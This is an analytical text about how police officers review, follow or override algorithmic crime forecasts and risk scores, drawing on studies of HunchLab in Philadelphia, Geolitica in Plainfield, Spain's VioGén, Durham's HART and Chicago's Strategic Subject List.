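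On a Monday morning in 2016, an officer in a Swiss police station imported the weekend's burglaries and ran the program, which produced alerts for areas with an increased risk over the next 72 hours. The officer checked the data behind each alert and dismissed one because the break-in seemed to come from trouble in a relationship, so a professional burglar who would strike again in the neighbourhood was unlikely to be responsible. For the other alerts, the officer wrote short memos with a coloured map and recommended measures, and sent them to the central planning unit, which passed them on to local stations. Patrols could then pay extra attention to the areas, set up traffic controls or check people.

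The officer was a human in the loop in the full sense, able to stop an alert before it reached a patrol and aware of something relevant that the calculation did not account for. Both conditions matter. An analyst who sees only a coloured square and its score has no basis for rejecting it, even with full authority to do so.

People also checked the data before the software used them. The forces that Egbert and Leese studied usually ran the analysis between ten and eleven in the morning, after staff had reviewed and corrected the latest crime reports. The results were ready 15 to 30 minutes later. One force added an evening run but soon found it was little use. An officer compared the forecast to the weather report, which people want in the morning and don't need updated all day. The timing of the forecast therefore depended on how long staff took to check the records, and faster software would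 have made little difference.

Operators accepted or dismissed single alerts, and they also adjusted the software's settings so that its output fitted the rest of the force's work. Their departments supported them in arguing against the algorithm's recommendations. A changed setting has wider effects than a dismissed alert because it influences every later map. It is also harder for an outsider to notice, since a log that records only which alerts an operator approved would not show that the force had changed the rules for producing them.

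Dutch police developed the Crime Anticipation System, which uses machine learning to predict where crimes will occur, and assigned intelligence officers to explain its results to police managers. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of the system's introduction. The intelligence officers at first passed the predictions on, later interpreted them, and then began to select which ones managers would see. They could not find out how the algorithm had reached its results, and eventually they substituted their own judgement for its predictions.

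In both the Dutch and the Swiss arrangements, an algorithm produces a forecast and a trained person reviews it. The Swiss operator removed one alert for a stated reason, while the Dutch officers largely disregarded the system. That was the opposite of automation bias, but it also creates an accountability problem, because managers who believe they are acting on a statistical forecast may be acting on a colleague's opinion. They would then look for the cause of a mistake in the wrong place.

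The trials in Kent and Los Angeles suggest that analysts who choose locations on their own do worse than an algorithm, so replacing its predictions altogether may reduce accuracy. Those trials did not test the Swiss force's approach, in which an analyst could remove the algorithm's mistakes, so they don't show whether such interventions improve a forecast. Dismissing an alert because of a known fact about the burglary is easier to defend than dismissing it because the map looks odd.

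### Patrol officers in Philadelphia

Even after a forecast passes the analysts' review, its effect depends on the officers who receive it. Researchers observed this stage in Philadelphia, where the police ran a citywide experiment in 2015 and 2016. The police used HunchLab, a program from the local company Azavea that combined crime records with data such as household income, bus stop density and distance to schools. For each eight-hour shift, it marked three 500-by-500-foot squares in every district.

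Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, report its design and results. The researchers divided 20 police districts at random into four groups of five:

- In awareness districts, officers heard about the squares at roll call and were to pay attention to them when they could.
- In marked car districts, a marked police car also patrolled the squares as its main task.
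- In unmarked car districts, officers did the same in an unmarked car, often in plain clothes.
- In control districts, police had no access to the forecasts and worked as usual.

The first phase covered property crime during the day, and the second covered violent crime in the evening and at night. Each lasted about three months, and the researchers assigned the districts again for the second phase.

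HunchLab's developers had already added a small random element that moved the squares around, because officers in another city had complained that it was boring to keep going to the same place. This made the forecasts slightly less accurate, but the researchers accepted it because bored officers might not have patrolled the squares at all.

Eight researchers rode along in the marked and unmarked cars for 101 shifts. Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher analysed their notes in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*. Many officers distrusted the forecasts. One complained that a square had disappeared from the map shortly before a homicide happened there. Two others said that the software had sent them to the same quiet squares three nights in a row. They also recalled that the map had not changed after a homicide about a block outside a square, although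 they expected a revenge shooting nearby. The researchers did not compare this account with the maps.

Other officers thought the idea was hopeless. One pointed to a man petting a watering can and asked how anyone could claim to predict the next burglary. Several wanted patrol officers to choose the squares. Yet officers and supervisors accepted the department's ordinary crime maps, which used the same crime data. Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher suggest that officers with a crime map can interpret for themselves what has happened, whereas officers with a forecast are told where to go.

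Workload caused some of the strongest resentment. The department received no extra officers for the experiment, so each car dedicated to it left one fewer to answer emergency calls. One officer pointed to ten waiting jobs and made clear that the squares would not come first. Others were angry because they thought they could not leave to help colleagues. The rules allowed them to back up an officer who asked for assistance, but many did not understand this early in the experiment.

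Some officers saw benefits. One with years of experience in a district discovered streets she had never patrolled, and others had more time to talk to residents and gather information. But officers in quiet squares also dealt with people for reasons that had little to do with the forecast. On one evening of the violent crime phase, officers sent out because of a forecast of shootings and robberies stopped a woman for begging outside a shop, recorded her details and told her to move on. Later they sent a group of children indoors because of a curfew.

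The officers' complaints are good evidence of whether they would follow a forecast, but poor evidence of its accuracy. Predicted crimes are so rare in any one square that Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher knew of no case of officers coming across one in progress. Patrol therefore gives officers little chance to tell a useful forecast from a useless one. The officers also spoke with a researcher in the back of the car, which may have made some more guarded and others more outspoken.

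Officers followed the forecasts for only part of the day, even when patrolling the squares was their main task. The observers recorded at least 50 per cent coverage of the patrol areas for about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift. Arrests, breakdowns and staff shortages partly explain this. A police chief who reads that a car "patrolled the predicted areas" can expect similarly partial coverage.

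### British officers and forecasts of the obvious

Officers in Britain raised a different objection. Sandhu and Fussey's *The 'uberization of policing'?* (2020) draws on interviews in 2017 and 2019 with 40 people from four large UK police organisations, including patrol officers, detectives, data analysts and developers of predictive software.

Many people who had worked with the software said its predictions only repeated what they already knew. The head of a digital policing unit noted that it had predicted retail theft in shopping centres. Specialists in particular crimes could find the software disrespectful, and one felt a machine was replacing his expertise. Officers also understood that police records depend on what their colleagues choose to write down. If an officer lets someone off with a warning or puts an incident in a different category, the software receives different data about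 the area.

The British officers called the forecasts obvious, while those in Philadelphia often called them wrong. Both complaints can be true of the same map. A square around a shopping centre may have far more theft than the average street, so the forecast is better than chance. But local officers already know about the theft, and on most shifts none will occur there.

Sandhu and Fussey conclude that officers will keep deciding how far to trust the software, and that a few were already reluctant to use it as instructed. But their interviews record what participants said about their work, not how often they ignored a prediction. The researchers found participants through senior officers and personal recommendations, and don't claim that the group represents British police in general.

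### Did the patrols reduce crime?

Some of the few experimental results on what police should do with a forecast come from Philadelphia. The table shows the number of property crimes in and around the predicted squares divided by the number expected from the control districts. A ratio of 0.69 means 31 per cent fewer crimes than expected.

| Patrol type | Ratio of property crimes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
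| Awareness at roll call | 1.11 | 0.43 to 2.75 |
| Unmarked car | 1.13 | 0.43 to 2.84 |
| Marked car | 0.69 | 0.27 to 1.78 |

The marked cars had the best result, but its confidence interval runs from 73 per cent fewer crimes to 78 per cent more. In the eight hours after the cars left, the chance of a property crime was about 40 per cent lower than expected, but this was not statistically significant either. Violent crime was higher than expected in the awareness and marked car districts, though Ratcliffe and colleagues warn against reading much into that because the numbers were tiny. The five control districts together had only 24 violent crimes in and around the squares during the three months of evening shifts.

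The researchers call the property crime result "substantial" in practical terms but acknowledge that it isn't statistically significant. A more cautious reading is that marked cars may have helped, but the experiment was too small to tell. Telling officers about the squares at roll call had no visible benefit. This matters for police forces that buy a forecast and only add it to the morning briefing, the cheapest way to use one.

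Even a clear success would not have shown that the software helped, because the control districts had neither the forecast nor a dedicated car. If crime fell where a marked car patrolled the squares, that could have been due to the car alone. To isolate the software's effect, the researchers would have needed another group in which marked cars patrolled locations chosen by an analyst or a simple crime map. They state that they were testing police tactics, not the program. In the control districts, 14 per cent of property crimes fell in and around the squares, an area that made up about 7 per cent of the districts. That is twice the share expected by chance, under rules that made the software choose three squares even in quiet districts.

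In *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe examined why the experiment produced such uncertain results. Only one of the four alternative designs they worked through had an acceptable chance of detecting a real effect. It used larger patrol areas, where more crimes happen. Larger areas would make an evaluation easier but put more residents under closer police attention, and Taylor and Ratcliffe argue that police must count this as a drawback. They also report a graphical analysis suggesting that the marked cars reduced property crime across whole districts. Such a wide effect was described as unlikely in the main report on the experiment, so the evidence for it is thin.

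HunchLab could use dozens of variables, and its log files recorded which ones had mattered for each type of crime. Azavea sold the program to ShotSpotter in 2018, and the files were no longer available by the time Ratcliffe and colleagues wrote up the experiment, so it is probably no longer possible to find out which variables mattered. The researchers could not have told a resident why a particular street had received a patrol car every day.

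### What the Plainfield match rate measures

The news organisation The Markup found that Geolitica, the software formerly called PredPol, had a success rate of under 0.5 per cent in Plainfield, New Jersey. It published its findings with Wired, whose *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) reports that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions matched a crime of the predicted type.

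The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) explains the method. The journalists obtained predictions for 297 days in 2018 from an unsecured online storage site, and crime reports and patrol records from the city's police. They left out every prediction where an officer had visited the box during the shift, because the visit might have prevented a crime. They counted a remaining prediction as correct if police recorded a crime of the predicted type in the box during that shift. They drew the boxes slightly larger than Geolitica had, which made predictions more likely to count as correct.

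Of the 5,722 predictions for robbery and aggravated assault, 32 (0.6 per cent) were correct, compared with 0.1 per cent of predictions for burglary.

These figures measure precision, the share of predictions that were correct, which cannot be high when there are many more predictions than crimes. Police recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in the whole period, so precision would have been 1.4 per cent even if each crime had matched one prediction. Geolitica predicted 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10 per cent. If a report of any crime counts as a match, precision rises to 18 per cent. A vendor and a critic can therefore each cite a figure that suits them for the same forecasts.

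A fairer test is to compare the forecasts with chance. The Markup concluded that Geolitica did only slightly better than someone throwing darts at a map. A rough calculation supports this for burglary but not for robbery and assault. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or about 465 of the journalists' boxes. With 139 robberies and assaults in 297 days, a randomly chosen box would contain one during about 0.05 per cent of twelve-hour shifts. Geolitica's success rate of 0.6 per cent is about eleven times as high. For burglary the chance rate is about 0.04 per cent, and the software did roughly twice as well.

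Beating chance is a low standard, because crime is concentrated in few places and officers know many of them. Elgin, Illinois, had stopped using the software. Its police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote in a 2019 thesis quoted by The Markup that many officers there believed their own experience led them to similar predictions. To justify its price, a forecast would have to predict crime better than a simple map of past crimes, and the Plainfield analysis does not include that comparison.

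The match rate also leaves out unreported crimes and does not measure whether patrols would have deterred anyone. Plainfield had a contract for 80 predictions a day, but officials said that the police department had rarely, if ever, used the software to direct patrols. The city would therefore have been a poor place to study deterrence. Officers were in a predicted box at the right time in only 129 of 23,760 cases, and the officials insisted that even these were coincidences.

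This may have happened outside Plainfield too. In an earlier investigation, The Markup compared predictions with arrests in 11 police departments and found that arrest rates in the marked areas were the same whether or not Geolitica had predicted a crime there that day. Officers may have ignored the forecasts, or they may have visited the areas without making more arrests. Patrol records would show which, but only Plainfield supplied enough of them. One other department supplied two days of records, and the rest said they had no such data or couldn't make it public.

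### Forecasts that give orders

A police force that has paid for forecasts may try to make officers follow them. In Britain, a chief inspector told Sandhu and Fussey about a smartphone app he was helping to develop. It would alert officers near a predicted hot spot, as Uber alerts a driver to a passenger. Officers would tap to accept, and the app would direct them to the place and give them a task, such as patrolling on foot for 20 minutes.

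The chief inspector and a software developer expected officers to resist. They proposed awarding officers points for reaching a hot spot and for completing the task there, publishing the scores, and having senior officers recognise the highest scorers. The chief inspector explained that officers prefer to drive on main roads towards the city centre, so they miss the hot spots on side streets.

With such an app, the officer could still decline a task, so the forecast would formally count as decision support. But the supervisor who used to choose where to send people would have no part in the assignment, and an officer who often declined would fall behind in a public ranking. Officers would lose points even for declining with a sensible reason, such as knowing that the burglar is in custody, so their doubts would no longer work as a check on the forecast.

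In the United States, SoundThinking (formerly ShotSpotter) already owned HunchLab when it began moving customers of Geolitica (formerly PredPol) to its own similar product in 2023. Sam Klepper, a senior vice president at SoundThinking, told The Markup that the company had not bought the source code of Geolitica's prediction model. Evidence on PredPol's accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the product those customers use now.

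SoundThinking's current product is ResourceRouter. Experiments with its predecessors do not show whether ResourceRouter can assign a patrol or a drone without a supervisor's approval. A city council could find out by asking its police whether officers see assignments before a supervisor approves them, and whether the system records the assignments that supervisors change.

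## Risk scores for people and how officers use them

A risk score for a named person stays in that person's file, where the next officer, a prosecutor or a judge may read it, whereas police can ignore a forecast about a street without anyone noticing. In Spain, such a score determines how much police protection a woman receives after reporting her partner. An English force used one to decide which offenders to look at first, and police in Durham and Chicago scored people to choose candidates for rehabilitation or closer attention. In all these places, officers formally made the final decision, but disagreeing with the score could use up their time and resources or damage their reputation.

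### How VioGén sets the level of protection

Spain's interior ministry launched the VioGén system in 2007 for cases of violence by men against current or former female partners. Police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, describes how the assessment works. After a woman reports an assault, an officer completes a form about the violence, the man's behaviour and the woman's circumstances. From 2019 the form had 35 indicators, such as whether the man had used a weapon or had become more aggressive in the past six months. The officer marks each one as present or absent.

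The software then calculates a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₅x₃₅

Each x is 1 if the indicator is present and 0 if it is absent, and each w is the weight of that indicator. Indicators more closely linked to repeat violence in past cases have larger weights. Juan José López Ossorio, the ministry psychologist in charge of the system, declined to disclose the exact formula to AlgorithmWatch for its article *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). But Eticas found the cut-offs for the version used before 2019, where scores could range from 0 to about 77. A score up to 9.353 meant negligible risk, up to 21.886 low, up to 34.715 medium, up to 45.284 high, and above that extreme.

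Suppose a woman's answers add up to 20.9, which is low on that scale. A neighbour then tells the officer that the man threatened her with a knife. If the weapons indicator has a weight of 1.5, the total rises to 22.4 and the risk level to medium, which changes how much protection she gets.

Officers do not always have that conversation. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid reported her husband to police near Madrid, and VioGén rated her risk as low. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. Neighbours had heard her screams on the night of the attack, but they told the New York Times, in an investigation reprinted in The Star, that police had not interviewed them. The police have not released the assessment, so nobody outside the force can tell whether the neighbours' answers would have changed her risk rating.

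Since 2019 the software has made a second calculation, the H-scale, which estimates the risk that the man will kill the woman. A high result can raise her risk level automatically. The software also attaches a notice to the police file that recommends a further expert assessment to the judge and prosecutor.

The current version, VioGén-2, has been in use since October 2024, and a new protocol came into force in mid-2025, according to the Spanish Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The protocol, the Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), abolished the "negligible" level and kept the other four. At each level, police must immediately take the measures for that level and those for the levels below it. The case numbers in the table are from the Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento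 integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025).

| Level | Active cases, 31 October 2025 | Examples of compulsory measures | Routine reassessment within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,006 | Emergency numbers, safety advice, calls or visits | 90 days, or 60 if court measures are in force |
| Medium | 14,753 | Personal interview, occasional checks at her home and workplace | 30 days |
| High | 988 | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, request for an electronic tag | 7 days |
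| Extreme | 23 | Permanent protection in person, intensive monitoring of the man | 72 hours |

About 85 per cent of active cases are at the low level, so the line between low and medium matters most in practice. In the earlier version, López Ossorio set the lines to leave few women who would suffer new violence below the first one, put most serious cases at medium or higher, and match the size of each group to the resources available to protect it.

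Eticas goes too far when it concludes from the last aim that the system gives out only as many "extreme" ratings as police can afford, and that funding cuts directly reduce women's chances of protection. The developers fixed the cut-offs in advance using a sample of cases from 2015, and under the 2025 protocol the cut-offs do not change while the system runs. The protocol also rules out machine learning. Even so, a judgement about police budgets helped determine a number that appears to measure only danger, and the officer using the system cannot remove that judgement.

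### Officers can raise the level but not lower it

Under the 2025 protocol, the officer makes the final decision and may agree or disagree with the software. The protocol calls the forms "semi-actuarial", meaning that professionals can adjust a calculated result. But the detailed rules let officers raise the risk level, not lower it. They may raise it if there are signs of danger that the form does not capture and more protection seems necessary. The same rule applies to every later reassessment, and Eticas describes the same restriction in the earlier version.

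An officer who thinks the software has overestimated the danger can still influence the result by changing the answers. Officers may complete the first form as often as necessary within 72 hours, before the final version goes to the court. At later reassessments, new answers can also produce a lower level. Both options exist so that officers can correct and update information, but they could also let an officer override the software without any log recording it as an override. *Algorithmic policing* (Marciniak, 2022) cites research on offender managers who chose their inputs so that the risk score matched their own judgement. It is unknown whether Spanish officers do this.

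The one-way rule makes sense if a missed danger is worse than an unnecessary precaution. A woman whose risk level is set too low may be left alone with someone who is about to attack her, whereas a level set too high mainly takes up police time. But it also burdens the man. At the high level, police make frequent random checks on his movements, possibly before any court has convicted him, and an officer who doubts the score cannot simply cancel them.

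The software sets a minimum risk level, which an officer can raise but not lower. The Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*, an undated description for the public, says that the system assigns the level but does not mention that officers can change it. For most women, this description is accurate if the usual figure for how often officers change the level is right.

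### Where the 95 per cent figure comes from

Officers are widely reported to keep the risk level assigned by the software in 95 per cent of cases. AlgorithmWatch attributed this figure to an unnamed 2014 study, and Eticas credits it to a 2014 doctoral thesis by Zurita Bayona. The thesis was not fully independent of the system's developers, because *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book by González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas published by the ministry, lists Jorge Zurita Bayona as a collaborator.

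In 2024 officials gave the New York Times the same figure of about 95 per cent. The article does not explain whether they had made a new count or were repeating the old one. If they were repeating it, the figure was ten years old and predated the 2019 form and the H-scale, so it would not be evidence of how officers use VioGén-2.

The 95 per cent figure is the share of cases in which officers kept the score, although Eticas at one point describes it as the share of officers who chose not to change the score. It does not show how the changes were spread across officers. Five per cent of officers may have made all of them while the rest always complied, or every officer may have changed one score in twenty and so exercised some judgement.

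Since officers cannot lower a level, the 5 per cent they changed must all have been raised. Any officer who thought a level was too high had to accept it, so the 95 per cent left unchanged include an unknown number that officers disagreed with.

A high acceptance rate does not prove that officers trust the software too much. The officer has already judged whether each indicator is present, so the result partly reflects the officer's own view. If the software is usually right, a careful reviewer will also accept most of its results. To distinguish careful review from automation bias, a researcher would need to compare outcomes for women whose risk levels officers raised with outcomes for similar women whose levels they left unchanged.

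Eticas calls VioGén "in practice, an automated system with minimal and inconsistent human oversight". The 95 per cent figure alone cannot support such a strong claim, but Eticas also cites a 2020 study which observed that officers relied more on the automatic result when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. That would be more worrying than a high acceptance rate, because the software does not become more accurate when officers are busier.

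### What 55 of 98 homicides reveal about accuracy

According to government figures from 2024, current or former partners had killed 247 women since 2007 after police assessed the women with VioGén. The ministry declined to disclose these women's risk levels, so The New York Times examined reports that a Spanish judicial agency published between 2010 and 2022. The reports gave the risk levels of 98 women whose partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of them (56 per cent) at negligible or low risk.

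This count shows that most of these women were entitled only to the lighter forms of protection. It can't show how accurate the score is, because it leaves out everyone who survived. At the time, 83 per cent of all active cases were at the negligible or low level. If the score had no predictive value, about 81 of the 98 women should have come from those levels and about 17 from medium risk or above. In fact, 43 had been at medium risk or above. The score therefore seems to have separated more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones, though far from reliably.

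That comparison is rough because the share of cases at each level changed over the years. In 2015 about 94 per cent of active cases were at the two lowest levels, which would make the contrast with chance even larger. Police protection may also make the score look worse than it was, because any killings that patrols prevented among women at the higher levels are missing from the 98.

The ministry similarly argued in its defence that the risk levels assigned to homicide victims do not give an accurate picture of the system, because some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and others were committed by a different partner. It also said that homicide is hard to predict because it is so rare. About 0.03 per cent of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 were killed after an assessment.

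In its developers' study, the H-scale identified 84 per cent of the cases that ended in homicide and correctly cleared 60 per cent of the others. But only about three of every 10,000 women who report violence are later killed. At those rates, the H-scale would identify two or three of them and also flag about 4,000 women whose partners will not kill them, which is more than any police force could guard.

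New assaults are much more common than homicides, so they are a better test of the main score. A common measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen woman who suffers new violence has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. López Ossorio and colleagues reported values between 0.658 and 0.8 in 2017, so the score is useful but often ranks a woman who suffers new violence below one who does not. The researchers helped to build the system, and the government has refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

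The ministry claims that VioGén has "incontestably" reduced violence. According to government figures, repeat attacks fell from 40 per cent of cases in 2007 to about 15 per cent. The fall is consistent with the ministry's claim but does not prove it, because many other things changed in that time, including the law, police training and the number of women who report violence. There is also no control group, because police cannot ethically leave some women unassessed.

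A woman with a low rating may still be in danger. By the ministry's count, about 8 per cent of women at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those at low risk reported further harm. When the ministry abolished the negligible level in 2025, it acknowledged that some of these cases had later involved serious attacks. The change removed a misleading label, but much of the difference in protection remains, because the old negligible cases now belong to the low level, which has the lightest compulsory measures.

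Madrid's regional government found that three of the last four women allegedly killed by partners or former partners in the region since October 2025 had been rated low risk, and it asked for a thorough review of the questionnaires. About 85 per cent of active cases nationally are rated low risk, so three out of four is close to what chance alone would produce, and four cases are too few to judge a questionnaire by. The ministry could settle much of this argument by publishing how many women at each risk level suffered new violence within, say, six months.

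### What Eticas could learn without access

Eticas had offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit of VioGén. The offer did not lead to one, so Eticas examined the system from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, an organisation of women who have survived domestic violence. The two organisations interviewed 31 women who had gone through the system, surveyed seven lawyers and analysed public records on 126 women whose partners had killed them after a police report.

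More than 80 per cent of the women interviewed described problems with the questionnaire. Some had to answer while still in shock, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. About a third did not know what risk level the system had given them. The women were recruited through a survivors' network, so these percentages do not describe all victims, but the interviews show how errors can enter the form before the software calculates a risk level. A woman in southern Spain told the New York Times that she had repeatedly received a low rating because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell officers everything. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her level rose to extreme. The 2025 protocol now requires officers to tell each woman her level and the main reasons for it.

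The statistical part is weaker. Eticas counted a homicide as a "false negative" if the woman had reported violence but had no protection order, and found 71 such cases among the 126. That is also 56 per cent, but it measures something different from the New York Times figure. Judges decide on protection orders, and may refuse one to a woman with a high score or grant one to a woman with a low score.

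The same problem affects the audit's best-known finding, that women without children "were systematically assigned lower risk scores". The records contained no scores. They showed that 48 of 100 murdered women with children had received protection, compared with 6 of 21 without children. A gap at least this large would appear by chance in roughly one in ten such samples even if having children made no difference to protection. The finding justifies a study with the ministry's data, but it does not show that the algorithm is biased.

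Judges can correct a wrong score, but they can also repeat the mistake. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman reported that her husband had punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later he killed her. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately and to protect her. The judge's review was not fully independent of the police and the software, because it relied partly on the score they had produced.

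### An English force's score for offenders

VioGén calculates a score when someone reports violence. The English force in Marciniak's study calculated one for every suspect and convicted offender in its database and updated the scores regularly. Budget cuts had led the force to look for a new way to set priorities. It disbanded teams that specialised in particular crimes and told officers to concentrate on the people likely to cause the most harm. The force had used the scores continuously since 2016.

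Each score is the product of two numbers:

score = risk of reoffending × harm

The risk comes from a decision tree, a model that sorts people into groups through a series of questions, such as how long ago they last offended, how many offences they have committed and how much time usually passes between them. The developers trained it on two years of data about prolific offenders. The harm value adds up the crimes in the person's whole criminal career, using a fixed number for each type, for example 100 for murder and 40 for burglary.

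In a hypothetical example, a man with three burglary convictions has a harm value of 3 × 40 = 120. If the decision tree puts his risk of reoffending at 0.5, his score is 120 × 0.5 = 60. A woman with one old murder conviction and a risk of 0.1 scores 100 × 0.1 = 10, so officers would look at the burglar first. If someone wrongly records the burglar as a murder suspect, his harm value rises to 220 and his score to 110, even if his estimated risk stays the same.

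A chief inspector in the force described a similar case, in which a woman appeared on the priority list after being one of more than 20 people arrested in a murder inquiry. She was not charged, but the arrest raised her score. The developers said that only convictions and cases awaiting a court decision were supposed to count. The chief inspector didn't recognise her name, read the files and removed her from the list. Another officer pointed out that a single tick box separates a suspect from a witness. Before the scores, ticking the wrong box might have left an error in a forgotten file, but now it could bring someone to the attention of the whole force.

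The software made this check fairly easy. Officers could see the risk, the harm value and a separate figure for recent offending, and could read the case files on the same platform. They could also filter the list by area, age, type of offence or date of release from custody. Few patrol officers with a printed crime map could investigate a marked square this way. A spreadsheet on the platform explained how the software calculated the scores, but the officers understood the method only in general terms.

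Officers also knew what the scores missed. A detective described a woman who received threats by post and was later stabbed. The software gave little warning because the case escalated quickly and had no earlier history. A neighbourhood sergeant dealt with frequent low-level offending in the town centre, which residents cared about but which produced low scores. But in another case, officers had treated a dispute between two brothers as a routine domestic incident until a high score led a colleague to look at one brother's history. The force then put stronger safeguards in place.

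These accounts come from seven interviews in 2018. Marciniak found the participants through a list of "power users", people who had given the developers feedback or used the software most. They were probably more enthusiastic than their colleagues and better at spotting errors. The study therefore shows that officers can question a score when they have the files and some experience, but not how often the rest of the force did. Marciniak did not measure whether the scores were accurate or biased.

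### The fear of ignoring a high score

Several officers in Marciniak's interviews worried about what would happen if they missed a warning. The chief inspector imagined someone asking, after a serious crime, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" Before the force had scores, an officer who overlooked a dangerous person among thousands of records could blame the workload. That excuse was much weaker once the software had put the person's name near the top of a list.

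Following a high score therefore protected officers, because they could later defend the decision by pointing to it. They were allowed to ignore the score, but this carried a new risk because they needed to explain why. Senior officers in resource meetings used the scores as their reference point even though they knew less about the cases. Marciniak calls the score an "obligatory passage point", a sociological term for something everyone has to deal with before they can act.

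Officers did not have time to work with everyone who scored highly. The chief inspector said that working with one person could take three to six months, while new names might appear at the top of the list every two weeks. No policy governed whether to drop an existing case for a new one, so the chief inspector relied on "gut instinct" and tried to manage perhaps the top one or two people. A record that officers had reviewed all the highest scores would not be evidence that they had acted on them.

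Officers' responses to a high score also depended on what other services could offer. They could arrange help with housing, drug treatment or mental health, but cuts had reduced those services too. It was often easier to make an arrest or get a court order. Detectives prioritised arresting high-scoring people, even for minor offences such as shoplifting. If an arrest leads to a conviction, the person's harm value rises and their score may rise too, which creates a feedback loop like those in place-based systems. Marciniak warns that better prioritisation could make police very efficient at arresting the same people while doing little to prevent further harm.

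### Durham's custody tool and Chicago's list

Two other systems for scoring people, Chicago's Strategic Subject List and Durham's HART, are no longer used. HART was already out of use when Marciniak's study appeared in 2022. Marciniak links the end of such tools to civil rights concerns, poor results and difficulty maintaining them.

The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) helped custody officers in Durham, in north-east England, decide what to do with people after an arrest. Marion Oswald and colleagues described it in a 2018 article. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It sorted people into three groups by whether they would probably commit a serious offence, a less serious one or none over the next two years. Those in the middle group could join Checkpoint, a programme that let people avoid prosecution if they kept to an agreement about their behaviour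 and treatment.

Officers were to treat HART's forecast as advice and decide for themselves. The developers deliberately made the model cautious because they considered it worse to miss a future violent offender than to rate a harmless person as high risk. Overestimating risk in Durham could deny someone the chance to avoid a criminal prosecution, whereas in Spain it usually gives a woman more protection. An officer's power to overrule a high rating therefore mattered more in Durham than it would in a system that only provided help.

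Chicago's police gave their shooting-risk list to local commanders. In a 2016 article, Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood evaluated the 2013 pilot, which covered 426 people. The early model used arrest records to identify people who had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim. Commanders were supposed to intervene before a shooting happened but received little practical guidance on how.

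People on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide than similar people who were not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that officers may have used the list to find suspects for shootings that had already happened. If so, officers used their considerable freedom to turn a prevention programme into a source of leads. Allowing officers to depart from a score does not protect people if nobody has explained to the officers what the score is for.

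### What makes an override costly

To raise a risk level in VioGén, an officer needs a sign of danger that the form doesn't cover. The rule doesn't require a supervisor's approval, but a higher level brings more compulsory work. If an officer raises a case without court measures from low to medium, the police must reassess it about twelve times a year instead of four. They must also interview the woman in person and make occasional checks at her home and workplace. If the unit lacks the staff, the officer has to inform superiors and record the problem in the system.

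Many units are already short of time. With the number of cases in October 2025, police across Spain had to complete at least 1,600 routine reassessments a day, even if every low-risk case was reassessed at the longest permitted interval. A commander in Seville told the New York Times that about 20 new cases arrived there each day, and a police union said that in some places one officer was responsible for more than 100 victims. Raising a low risk level creates more work for these officers, which may help to explain the 95 per cent figure, although nobody appears to have tested whether officers in busy units raise fewer levels.

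In the English force, by contrast, officers risked blame if they ignored a high score. Dealing with one took months of work, and no force can work with everyone near the top of the list, so officers had to take that risk constantly. Written reasons could protect them. An officer who noted that a score was high only because of an old offence or a mistaken arrest record would have an answer if something went wrong later. The chief inspector already reasoned this way and was content with a high score as long as someone had looked at it and made a decision.

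Having to explain every override in writing can also discourage officers from disagreeing with a score if they can accept it with one click. Requiring a supervisor's signature adds delay, and the officer may have to contradict the score in front of someone who knows the case mainly through that score. The Swiss burglary analysts, by contrast, had their department's support when they disagreed with the software. A police force could reduce the difference in effort by asking for a short reason for each override and for at least a random sample of accepted scores.

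Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, proposes that people state their own decision before they see the software's recommendation. In VioGén, the officer would complete the form, choose a risk level and only then see the calculated one. This would take little extra time, and the ministry would learn how often officers independently agree with the software and how often they think its level is too high. It would not add staff, so an officer who thought a woman was at medium risk might still record "low" on a day when nobody was free to visit her.

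## Automated flags that lead to stops and raids

Automated flagging software checks a constant stream of data and alerts the police when something fits a pattern, even if nobody has reported a crime. VioGén, by contrast, calculates a score only after a woman has reported violence and an officer has filled in a form.

A hypothetical rule flags any car registered more than 150 miles from the border that comes within 50 miles of it and turns back within 24 hours. Roadside cameras record each number plate with the place and time, and a database joins these readings into routes. As soon as a new reading completes the pattern, the car appears on an analyst's screen. The analyst messages an officer near the car, who follows it, waits for a traffic violation and pulls the driver over.

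A pattern flag, unlike a match with a list of stolen cars, is not based on a recorded crime. The driver usually did make the trip, but linking it to a crime is a guess that police can often test only by stopping the car.

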